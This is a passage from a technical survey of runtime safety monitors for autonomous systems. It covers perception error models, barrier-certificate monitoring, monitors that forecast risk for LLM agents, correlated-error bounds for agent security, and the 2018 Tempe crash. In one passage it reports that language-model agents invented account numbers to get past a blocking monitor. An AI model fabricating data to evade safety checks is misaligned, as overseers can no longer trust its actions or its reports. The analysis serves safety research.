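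*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark images. For an aircraft on the centreline pointing straight ahead, it gives counts for four of the network's possible outputs. Among these, the network was correct in 91 per cent of bright images and 44 per cent of dark ones. One heading error made up 4 per cent of these outputs in bright images and 54 per cent in dark ones.

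Suppose that half of all runs take place in the dark, and consider three images taken before the aircraft has moved noticeably. Because the light stays the same throughout a run, the probability of this heading error occurring three times in a row is about 16 per cent in the dark and almost zero in bright light, which averages to 8 per cent. A chain with a single table averaged over both conditions would use a probability of about 0.29 for each error and give 0.29^3, or about 2.5 per cent, for three in a row, which is too low by a factor of about three.

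Also, 49 per cent of runs have no such error, compared with the 36 per cent that the averaged chain predicts. The danger is concentrated in the dark runs. The averaged chain can overestimate or underestimate the overall risk of leaving the taxiway, depending on how many consecutive errors the aircraft can tolerate. The worrying case is an aircraft that leaves only after several errors in the same direction, because the chain then underestimates the risk.

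Correlation also makes the calculation for aborted runs unreliable. If a shadow causes the guard to reject one image, it will probably reject another taken from the same place. In the extreme case where the conditions of a run determine whether the guard rejects all its images or none, 17.9 per cent of runs would be aborted instead of one in a million. The actual figure could be anywhere in between, and an engineer would have to measure it on continuous recordings.

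As in the landing problem, a modeller can add states for persistent conditions, here with a separate error table for each kind of light. Zheng and colleagues recommend such scenario-dependent error models for connecting neural perception to the analysis of a whole system. Each table needs enough test images of its own, and errors may still persist for reasons the model leaves out, such as a skid mark. In a persistent condition, a guard that uses the same misleading image as the network may also fail for many frames in a row. A monitor that relies on a clock and a weather report does not share that weakness, though how far a monitor's failures depend on the system's still matters for any safety case.

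## Checking whether a learned safety certificate still holds

Engineers sometimes justify a controller with a mathematical certificate that gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident. If the certificate assumes a wrong model of the system, the true probability may exceed that bound. A monitor can look for signs of this during use, but the certificate is a statement about averages, so no single step can violate it. The monitor has to collect evidence over many steps and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough.

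### What a barrier certificate guarantees

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns every state a nonnegative number. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

These conditions limit the probability of an accident. Suppose B is 0.05 at the start and we follow each run until it becomes unsafe or ends. The expected value of B cannot rise, so its final value averages at most 0.05 over all runs. That final value is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in the rest, so at most 5 per cent of runs can have become unsafe.

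*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example. A number x starts between −0.4 and 0.4, and the system is unsafe if x reaches 1 or −1. At each step x becomes (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x · (1 − x²), where ξ is a random number between −1 and 1. The certificate is B(x) = x². The square of the random factor averages 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is therefore at most 0.16. The actual probability is zero, because no step can take x beyond ±0.77, so the bound from a valid certificate can be very loose. Although B does not rise on average, it can rise sharply in a single step. With ξ = 1, x goes from 0.4 to 0.67 and B from 0.16 to 0.45.

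For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn B from simulated steps, but it is then hard to ensure that B meets the condition on its expected value. Training checks this condition only at sampled states. Cao and colleagues simulate one next step from each, which gives a noisy estimate of the expected value. The real system may also have disturbances that the simulator lacks. One of the certificates Cao and colleagues learned was invalid even in the simulator, because at one state B was at most 0.127 while its expected next value was at least 0.133.

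Zhao and colleagues enlarge their error bounds in advance to allow for a limited distribution shift. Cao and colleagues instead use a monitor that tests during each run whether the certificate's condition still holds.

### Betting against the certificate

The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each step, bets that B will rise. If the size of the bet is λ, the step multiplies the stake by

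1 + λ · (B(next) − B(now)).

The monitor may choose λ using everything it has observed so far, provided it is between 0 and 1/B(now). The upper limit keeps the stake from becoming negative, since B cannot fall below zero. If B is now 0.2 and λ is 5, a rise in B to 0.22 multiplies the stake by 1.1, and a fall to 0.18 multiplies it by 0.9.

While the certificate's condition holds, the expected change in B is zero or negative, so the expected stake cannot grow. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and stops betting once the stake reaches 1/α. The expected final stake is still at most 1. If the probability of an alarm is p, the cases with an alarm contribute at least p/α to this expectation, so p is at most α. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitor runs.

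With α = 1 per cent, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 100 times its initial value. A stake that grows by 10 per cent per step gets there in 49 steps, because 1.1^49 is about 107. At 1 per cent per step, it takes 463 steps.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not work for this kind of continuous checking. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with what amounts to a fair coin and an interval recalculated after every toss. After any given toss, a 95 per cent interval contains the true value with at least 95 per cent probability. But if the tossing never stops, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever this happened would eventually raise a false one.

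The simplest betting rule always sets λ to 1/B(now). The stake then equals B(now)/B(start), so the monitor only tracks B itself. If B starts at 0.2 and α is 5 per cent, B would have to reach 4 before the alarm sounded, although unsafe states can have values as low as 1. Cao and colleagues use an adaptive rule that bets more when recent changes in B have been consistently upward, and nothing when they add up to a fall. Suppose B falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs back to 0.2. Under the simple rule, the stake drops from 1 to 0.1 and returns to 1. A monitor that bet nothing while B fell and the maximum while it rose would end with ten times its initial stake.

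### An alarm boundary that changes during the run

Many runs have a known maximum length of K steps. Cao and colleagues use this to vary the alarm boundary, which after t steps is

a^(K − t) / α.

When a = 1, the boundary is constant. A larger a raises the strength of evidence required early in the run, and a smaller a lowers it. The table shows the paper's three main settings for α = 1 per cent and a run of 400 steps.

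| Boundary | Stake needed, start to end | Steps to alarm at 10% growth | Limit on false alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict early | 5,460 to 100 | 82 | 1% |
| Constant | 100 | 49 | 1% |
| Lenient early | 37 to 100 | 39 | 2.7% |

The strict boundary is never below the constant one, so it cannot produce an earlier alarm. However, it makes false alarms early in the run rarer, with at most a 0.14 per cent probability of one in the first half. This would suit a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off. The lenient boundary gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a boundary fixed in advance that falls below 1/α at any step can exceed the permitted false-alarm rate.

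### How often and how soon the monitor raised an alarm

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with the limit on false alarms, α, set to 5 per cent. On two systems with valid certificates, the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed within this limit. With the constant boundary, the highest rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent.

They then tested two invalid certificates with the strict boundary. The first was for an oscillator and became invalid when a disturbance began at step 100. The monitor raised an alarm on 47 per cent of runs, although none became unsafe. The second was the learned certificate that was invalid from the start. The monitor again raised an alarm on 47 per cent of runs, and 43 per cent became unsafe without intervention. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent.

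In both cases the monitor raised no alarm in about 53 per cent of runs, even though the certificate was provably invalid. A run may avoid the states where the condition fails, or the violations may be too small to add up in time. With the second certificate, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach even the constant boundary, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms. The simple betting rule did worse, with an alarm rate above 5 per cent from only 18 and 24 per cent of starting states, compared with about 80 per cent for the adaptive monitor.

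The last experiment used a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to perform tasks such as opening a drawer, and a run became unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues introduced faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. After an alarm the arm locked its joints. Without this stop, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With α = 10 per cent, the results were:

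| Boundary | Faulty runs with an alarm | Runs leaving the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Strict early | 63 | 65 |
| Constant | 131 | 40 |
| Lenient early | 137 | 19 |

The constant boundary produced 6 fewer alarms than the lenient one but 21 more exits, so at least 15 of the extra exits happened because the alarm came too late. The lenient boundary allows a false-alarm rate of up to 27 per cent here. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent.

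Some faults drove the arm out of the workspace in 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. For exits preceded by an alarm, the median warning time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

The robot arm completed the task in 10 of the faulty runs with the stop, compared with 12 without it. Cao and colleagues then used data from additional monitored runs to correct the network's movement commands. With the correction, the arm completed the task in 101 of the 180 runs and left the workspace once.

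### What the guarantee leaves open

There is a limit on false alarms but none on missed detections. If the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate may hold, the violations may be small, or the run may not yet have reached the states where the condition fails. A run can also become unsafe while the certificate is valid. If B is 0.05 at the start, this can happen in up to 5 per cent of runs, with no violation for the monitor to detect. Cao and colleagues therefore describe their monitor as a test of the certificate, not as a predictor of accidents. A sudden failure, such as a broken brake, requires a separate monitor that responds to the danger directly.

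The false-alarm limit applies to one run, because the stake returns to 1 at the start of the next. Over 100 independent runs with α = 1 per cent, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 63 per cent. Setting α to 0.01 per cent for each run would reduce that probability to at most 1 per cent. The stake would then have to reach 10,000, which at 10 per cent growth per step takes 97 steps instead of 49.

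The monitor doesn't need a model of how the system moves, but it needs the full state to calculate B. For the robot arm, it read 134 values from the simulator, including the exact positions of objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its sensors. Estimation errors could make B appear to rise when it had not, and the proof would no longer guarantee the limit on false alarms. Cao and colleagues leave partly hidden states to future work.

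### Monitors that estimate probabilities

A requirement can also concern a system's probabilities themselves. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) consider a bank whose software should approve loans at similar rates for two groups of applicants. They assume that events follow a Markov chain with fixed but unknown probabilities, and that the monitor can observe every state. The monitor counts how often each transition occurs and updates a confidence interval in less than a millisecond after each observation.

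The simplest example is a coin that has come up heads in 36 of 67 tosses, which gives an estimated probability of heads of 0.54 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.70. The same method requires 738 applicants from each group to estimate the difference between two approval rates to within 0.1. If a bank retrains its approval software, the probabilities change and the old counts no longer describe the software. Each interval is also valid only at a single moment. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* adds wider intervals that hold at all times together.

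The same idea can test a whole Markov model like the one the landing monitor used. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) use the model to predict each next state and score the prediction once that state is known. One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. For example, a model of the car on an icy stretch might predict dry road with probability 1/2, more ice with 1/4 and leaving the road with 1/4. If an extra sensor reveals the car's state and the model is right, the model's average score is 0.625. If the true probabilities are instead 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8, its average score improves to 0.563 even though the model is wrong, because the car has become more predictable. A model with the correct probabilities would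 score 0.531. *Alignment Monitoring* therefore also compares two models on the same observations, using intervals that hold at all times.

In the experiments, the monitor found severely distorted models worse than the true model after 29 to 52 observations on average. For slightly distorted models, it took 71 to 105 observations on five of eight benchmarks and reached no conclusion within 1,000 observations on the other three. An engineer would not have the true model and would have to compare the learned model with a trusted older model or a crude baseline.

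### When some states are hidden

An outside auditor of the bank might see each applicant's group and the decision, but not the credit score. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, use two coins to explain why this makes estimation harder. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the observer cannot tell them apart. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, half of the tosses come up heads in the long run. If they instead pick one coin at random and keep it, the probability of heads before the choice is still one half, but every run will show about 90 or 10 per cent heads, so the observer cannot learn the overall probability from a single run.

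The monitor therefore needs stronger assumptions. The system must keep returning to all its states, and it must have settled into its long-run behaviour before monitoring starts. The designer must also know an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the system's state hardly depends on where it began. Without such a limit, a long stretch of similar observations might reflect only the part of the system that the run happened to be in.

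These assumptions can make the intervals very wide. For a lending model with 171 hidden states, the calculated limit on the mixing time was about 170,000 steps, and estimating the difference between the groups' approval rates to within 0.1 would have taken about a trillion observations. A simpler measure, the difference between the groups' approved applications as shares of all applications, still needed about 4 billion. The estimate had nearly settled after 700 million observations, but the interval still covered every possible value. A tighter limit on the mixing time would help, as would a method that avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out that the monitor is also unsuitable for properties over a limited period, because it estimates long-run averages.

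## Language-model agents and a driving system monitored as Markov chains

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, for example to control a household robot or a computer terminal. Many monitors for such agents check one action at a time, so they can miss dangers that build up from individually harmless steps, such as putting a fork in a microwave and then turning the microwave on. In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) learn a Markov chain from recordings of the agent at work and use it to warn of danger several steps ahead. They also applied the method, which they renamed ProbGuard in 2026, to a driving system.

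### From recorded runs to a warning

Experts first choose predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. One of Wang and Sun's rules is that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. This rule needs three predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the permitted time has run out. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so three predicates give at most eight. Predicate abstraction means replacing every moment of a recorded run with its abstract state. The experts also exclude impossible transitions, such as a broken object becoming whole again.

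The program then counts the transitions. In the microwave example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from the initial state led to a running microwave without a fork in it, so this transition gets a probability of 31/184, or about 0.17. A possible transition that was never recorded would get a probability of 0, and the monitor would treat it as impossible. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small constant to the count of every possible transition. With counts of 20, 10 and 0 and a constant of 1, the probabilities are 21/33, 11/33 and 1/33.

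While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the agent's abstract state, and a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from that state on. This probability is 1 minus a state risk without a fixed horizon. The method assumes that the monitor can determine whether each predicate is true, so the monitor needs no belief over hidden states.

In the stove example, the probability of staying safe is 0.86. A simple chain shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on is twice as likely to turn it off as to leave. Once it has left, it is twice as likely to return in time as to stay away too long. With x for the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and y for the same probability after the agent has left,

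x = 2/3 + 1/3 · y and y = 2/3 · x,

which gives x = 6/7, or about 0.86, and y = 4/7, or about 0.57.

The threshold in the example is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, the text that the language model reads before choosing its next action. The warning contains the risk and an instruction to reconsider. The monitor can also halt the agent or ask the user to approve the next step.

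Running the model checker took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Since the chain does not change during a run, ProbGuard can compute the probability for each abstract state in advance and look it up, which takes 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a similar monitor that uses a direct formula instead of a model checker, and reports that this takes less than a microsecond.

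### Turning a deadline into a countdown

Many traffic rules contain deadlines, and a predicate about the present moment does not record how much time is left. The 2025 version of the method checked at each moment whether the car had broken the rule during the previous 100 time frames. The 2026 version uses a countdown automaton.

Suppose a car must set off within three steps of the light turning green. When the light turns green, the automaton enters state 3, then moves to 2 and then to 1 while the car waits. It returns to its idle state if the car sets off, and enters the state "violated" if the car is still waiting after the third step. The monitor combines the automaton with the learned chain, so each combined state contains the traffic situation and the number of steps left.

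If the car sets off with probability 0.6 at each step of the chain, the probability of meeting the deadline is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, with three steps left. It falls to 0.84 with two steps left and 0.6 with one. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 therefore warns when two steps remain, and one with a threshold of 0.7 warns when one remains.

### Warning times and false alarms in driving

Wang and Sun tested the method in simulation on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in seven scenarios that lead to collisions or breaches of traffic law. The 2026 version learned from 30 runs per scenario. The table gives the warning times in seconds from the 2025 version. The monitor warns when the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. (The 2025 version stated its thresholds as risks, so its 0.3 appears here as 0.7.)

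| Rule in the scenario | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 38, part 2 | 15.84 | 1.00 | no warning |
| Law 51, part 5 | 15.16 | 0.01 | no warning |
| No collision (left turn) | 23.87 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Law 51, part 5 | 21.07 | 6.04 | no warning |
| Law 51, part 5 | 13.41 | 13.41 | no warning |
| No collision | 38.66 | 23.02 | no warning |
| Law 53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | no warning |

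The 2026 version reports a warning before the violation in every case evaluated. In two scenarios with deadlines, the warnings came up to 15.84 and 13.41 seconds before the violation, and their timing hardly depended on the threshold. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it again required a strict threshold.

Wang and Sun also ran the 2026 monitor on safe runs from six scenarios. The false-alarm rate was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7. At 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on safe and unsafe runs alike, so the 38.66 seconds of warning should not count as successful foresight. The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) gives 15.84 seconds as the longest warning without false alarms.

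The probabilities learned for the left-turn scenario may explain why the strict monitor raised so many alarms. When no road user with priority was ahead, the collision risk was 47 per cent for a nearly stationary car and 42 per cent for a moving one. When one was ahead, the risk was 57 per cent. The probability of staying safe was below 0.7 in all three situations, so a monitor with that threshold would raise an alarm whatever the car did. The risks are this high because the scenario is a stress test. Few left turns on ordinary roads end in a collision, so the same abstract states would have much lower risks there, and the designers would have to learn the chain again.

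Wang and Sun compared ProbGuard with REDriver, a monitor that warns when the robustness of a requirement becomes too low. They object that robustness mixes units, so a margin of 0.4 means different things for speed and distance, whereas probability always has the same scale. With a threshold of 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in two of the scenarios. But they took the thresholds from REDriver's original paper without adjusting them to these scenarios, so REDriver might perform better with better-chosen thresholds.

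### The household agent

The second evaluation used a simulated household robot and tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which is old by 2026 standards. Wang and Sun recorded 30 runs for each task to learn its chain. The results were:

| Monitor's response | Threshold | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
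| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the completions the agent achieved without a monitor. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but kept only 17.5 per cent of completions. Warning led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at a threshold of 0.5.

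The 2025 version compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a monitor that enforces handwritten rules. AgentSpec reduced unsafe runs to 19.79 per cent without reducing completions. Per 100 runs, ProbGuard's warnings prevented 6 more unsafe runs than AgentSpec but led to about 12 fewer completions. An engineer who can write good rules for a task may reasonably prefer AgentSpec. But ProbGuard needs only a definition of the unsafe state and recorded runs, and it can act before the last dangerous step.

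A run can both complete its task and become unsafe, and the results do not include how often this happened. The share of runs that completed the task safely therefore lies between 34 and 48 per cent with warnings, and between 19 and 59 per cent without a monitor. It is unclear whether the warnings increased the number of tasks completed safely, the measure Dantas and colleagues recommend for judging such monitors. They rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low" because it comes from one study in two simulated domains.

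### What 30 runs can establish

ProbGuard has a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. After enough runs, the learned probability of an event is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and Sun take the number of runs from *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) and set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05.

Small errors in a chain's transition probabilities can cause a large error in its predictions. In an example by Bazille and colleagues, a system usually stays where it is and occasionally moves to one of two end states. If it stays with probability 0.998 and moves to a safe or an unsafe end state with probability 0.001 each, its risk of ending up unsafe is 1/2. A learner that estimates the two small probabilities as 0.0015 for safe and 0.0005 for unsafe is off by only 0.0005 on each, but it predicts a risk of 1/4.

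The sample bound therefore includes as a factor the conditioning number, which measures how much a chain magnifies such errors. In the driving chains, the car stayed in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9 per cent at each step, and the conditioning number was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. The bound contains the square of this number, which multiplies the observations needed in each state by at least 10¹⁴. For the household tasks, where the agent moves steadily from one stage to the next, the conditioning number was between 1 and 481, and the bound required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Thirty runs are too few in either domain, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the monitors tested.

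For driving, Wang and Sun use another result from Bazille and colleagues, which omits the factor and requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Thirty runs are too few for this result as well. By Hoeffding's inequality, a failure probability estimated from 30 runs is only accurate to within about 0.25 at 95 per cent confidence. If 26 of 30 runs stayed safe, the estimated probability of staying safe would be about 0.87, but the true value could be as low as 0.62. The difference between 47 and 42 per cent in the left-turn scenario is also well within this error.

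Another limitation of the smaller bound is that it covers only the probability of failure from the initial state. Bazille and colleagues prove that, without smoothing, the learned chain's estimate of this probability equals the share of recorded runs that failed, so counting the failures would give the same estimate. A monitor needs the chain to estimate the probability of failure from later states in a run, which the bound does not cover.

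Wang and Sun reply that the bounds give the data needed for formal certification, while their experiments show that the monitor is effective in practice with much less. This is a reasonable defence of the monitor, since a warning can be useful without a proof. But with less data than the bounds require, the monitor's output is a score with an unknown error, and designers have to choose the threshold by testing the monitor on safe and unsafe runs. An interval model like Skurka and colleagues' would at least show how uncertain each probability is.

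### Whether the abstract states form a Markov chain

More data would not correct poorly chosen abstract states, which may not form a Markov chain if the predicates omit something that affects what happens next. Suppose that at green lights half the cars set off on the first step and half are stuck and never move. Over three steps, each pair of cars produces four waiting steps, three by the stuck car and one by the other, and one departure. A learner given only the state "waiting at a green light" therefore estimates the probability of setting off as 1/4 at every step. After one step of waiting, the chain gives a risk of 0.75², or about 0.56, of missing the three-step deadline. The true risk is 1, because any car still waiting is stuck.

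The countdown automaton does not correct this error, because ProbGuard adds the automaton after learning the chain, so the probability of setting off is the same at every count. The designers could learn separate probabilities for each count, but they would need more runs.

Language-model agents are especially likely to have this problem because the model's next action can depend on the whole conversation. An agent that has read "turn the stove off before you leave" behaves differently from one that has not, even if every predicate has the same value for both. Wang and Sun acknowledge that a coarse abstraction can bias the probabilities and that their statistical guarantee does not cover this bias.

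Designers can use new runs to test whether the abstraction leaves out something important. If the chain gives a state a risk of 0.3 but 60 per cent of new runs through that state become unsafe, it probably does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) includes such checks in its method, which fits a Markov chain to an agent's recorded runs and tests how well the chain matches them. *SafetyDrift* found that the point at which an agent can no longer avoid a violation depends on the type of task. ProbGuard partly allows for this by learning a separate chain for each household task, but each new task needs new recordings.

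### When the agent changes or reacts to warnings

The learned chain describes one agent in one setting. If the agent's developers replace gpt-4o-mini with a newer language model, or rewrite its instructions, the transition probabilities can change while the monitor keeps using the old ones. The monitor might then raise needless alarms if the new model is better, or miss necessary ones if it makes new kinds of mistakes. A monitor that scores the chain's predictions, such as the one in *Alignment Monitoring*, could detect the change, but only after enough new observations. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentGuard, which avoids a fixed model by learning an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs.

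Warnings also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose in the stove example the agent, once warned, turns the stove off nine times out of ten instead of two times out of three. Its probability of staying safe rises to about 0.96, but the monitor still calculates 0.86 and repeats the warning. This error only causes extra interruptions. It would be worse if the warning led the agent to try another unsafe route that rarely appeared in the recorded runs, where the chain's probabilities are least reliable.

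Dantas and colleagues report that in a study of customer-service tasks with two open-weight models, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents invented account numbers and other identifiers to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues suggest that ProbGuard avoids this problem because it issues warnings without blocking actions. No experiment has tested this directly, and the agent that received warnings still failed to complete a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

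### Bounding the risk when detector errors may be correlated

ProbGuard assumes that the truth values of its predicates are known. But an agent's monitor often has to rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong to tell whether a document contains confidential data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute the highest probability that an action breaks a security rule, given the error rates of such tools, without assuming that the errors are independent.

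In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outside company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, confidential data remain in the redacted file with probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk of a leak is

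0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272.

But the tool might fail only when file A is confidential, which would raise the probability of a leak from A from 0.09 to 0.1. The leaks from A and B might also never occur together, in which case their probabilities add up. The highest possible risk is therefore 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one, while a monitor that assumed independence would allow it.

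The difference is larger when an agent uses the same tool repeatedly. If it redacts a file twice and the failures are independent, the probability that both attempts fail is 0.1², or 1 per cent. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure may still be 10 per cent. The monitors for the landing aircraft and for TaxiNet also assumed independence between successive images.

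An exact calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. This turns the task into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. The result is never below the true maximum, so using it blocks every action that the exact calculation would block, but may also block some harmless ones.

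The tests used recorded agent runs with randomly generated error rates, each known only to lie within a range. The table shows, for a set of terminal tasks, the share of actions with too high an exact worst-case risk that each method blocked. The two methods that assume independence differ in which value they use from each range.

| Highest risk allowed | Independence, random value | Independence, upper limit | New method |
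|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70.2% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 63.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

Much of the apparent loss from assuming independence thus came from using random values instead of the upper limits. The remaining gap still matters for security, but the test measures agreement with the worst-case calculation, not actual leaks. If the errors were independent, some of the additional blocks would be unnecessary.

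Designers who know something about the correlations can specify it. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that confidential files tend to occur together, the true worst-case risk fell. With this correlation specified and the limit at 0.2, 60.6 per cent of the blocks by the method that assumed independence were justified, compared with 98.2 per cent for the new method. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per decision on average in the two sets of agent tasks.

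This monitor needs no model of how the agent behaves, because it evaluates the action the agent has just proposed. Replacing the language model therefore does not invalidate the monitor's bound, whereas it can invalidate ProbGuard's. For the same reason, the monitor gives no warning of what the agent may do several steps later.

The bound also becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent combines 20 files, each confidential with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 20 · 0.05 = 1, and the monitor blocks every attempt to send the result. If the files were confidential independently of one another, the risk would be about 0.64. The monitor also needs a description of what each command does to the data, which is difficult to provide when agents write and run their own scripts.

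Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot affect the tools' error rates. Engineers can measure how often a classifier misses confidential data in ordinary documents, but an attacker may write a document to deceive it. The measured error rate would then be too low, and the bound might be too low as well.

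## Two road accidents in which monitoring failed

Most of the evidence about monitors so far comes from simulations and recorded data. Two accidents, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, show how monitoring can fail on public roads. In both, an automated driving system misidentified the situation around it and then responded as its designers had intended for the situation it had identified.

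### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Uber had added its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's recorded data. This timeline follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

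| Seconds before impact | System's estimate of the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle, not in the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object, not moving | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle, not moving | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle driving along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle, not moving | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle riding along the next lane | none |
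| 1.5 | unknown object, not moving, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle in the car's path | recognises an emergency, suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle in the car's path | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after it.

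### Lost positions and a wrong prediction

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no fault. The first failure was in state estimation. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known direction of movement. A filtering monitor would have kept the information from those earlier positions in its belief.

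The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision. According to the NTSB's measurements, the pedestrian was about 10 feet from the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was about 20 feet from it and had just entered the nearer through lane, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. A straight line through these two positions would have put her about 43 feet from the central reservation at the moment of impact, inside the car's lane, which extended from about 33 to 47 feet. That prediction would have left almost four seconds to brake.

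The second failure was in prediction. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing in such places, so it knew that this happened.

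A monitor could also have treated the repeated changes in classification as a warning that the estimate was unreliable. Whether this would have been practical depends on how often the system reclassified harmless objects on ordinary drives.

### The suppressed alarm and the missing fallback

The system recognised an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

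At 43 mph, a car travels more than 60 feet in a second. If the system could still avoid the collision after the delay without exceeding its braking limits, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, the limit on how fast braking could increase would still have left an impact speed of between 30 and 35 mph. With the higher limit that Uber later adopted, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Braking within either limit could have prevented the collision only if the prediction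 had come earlier.

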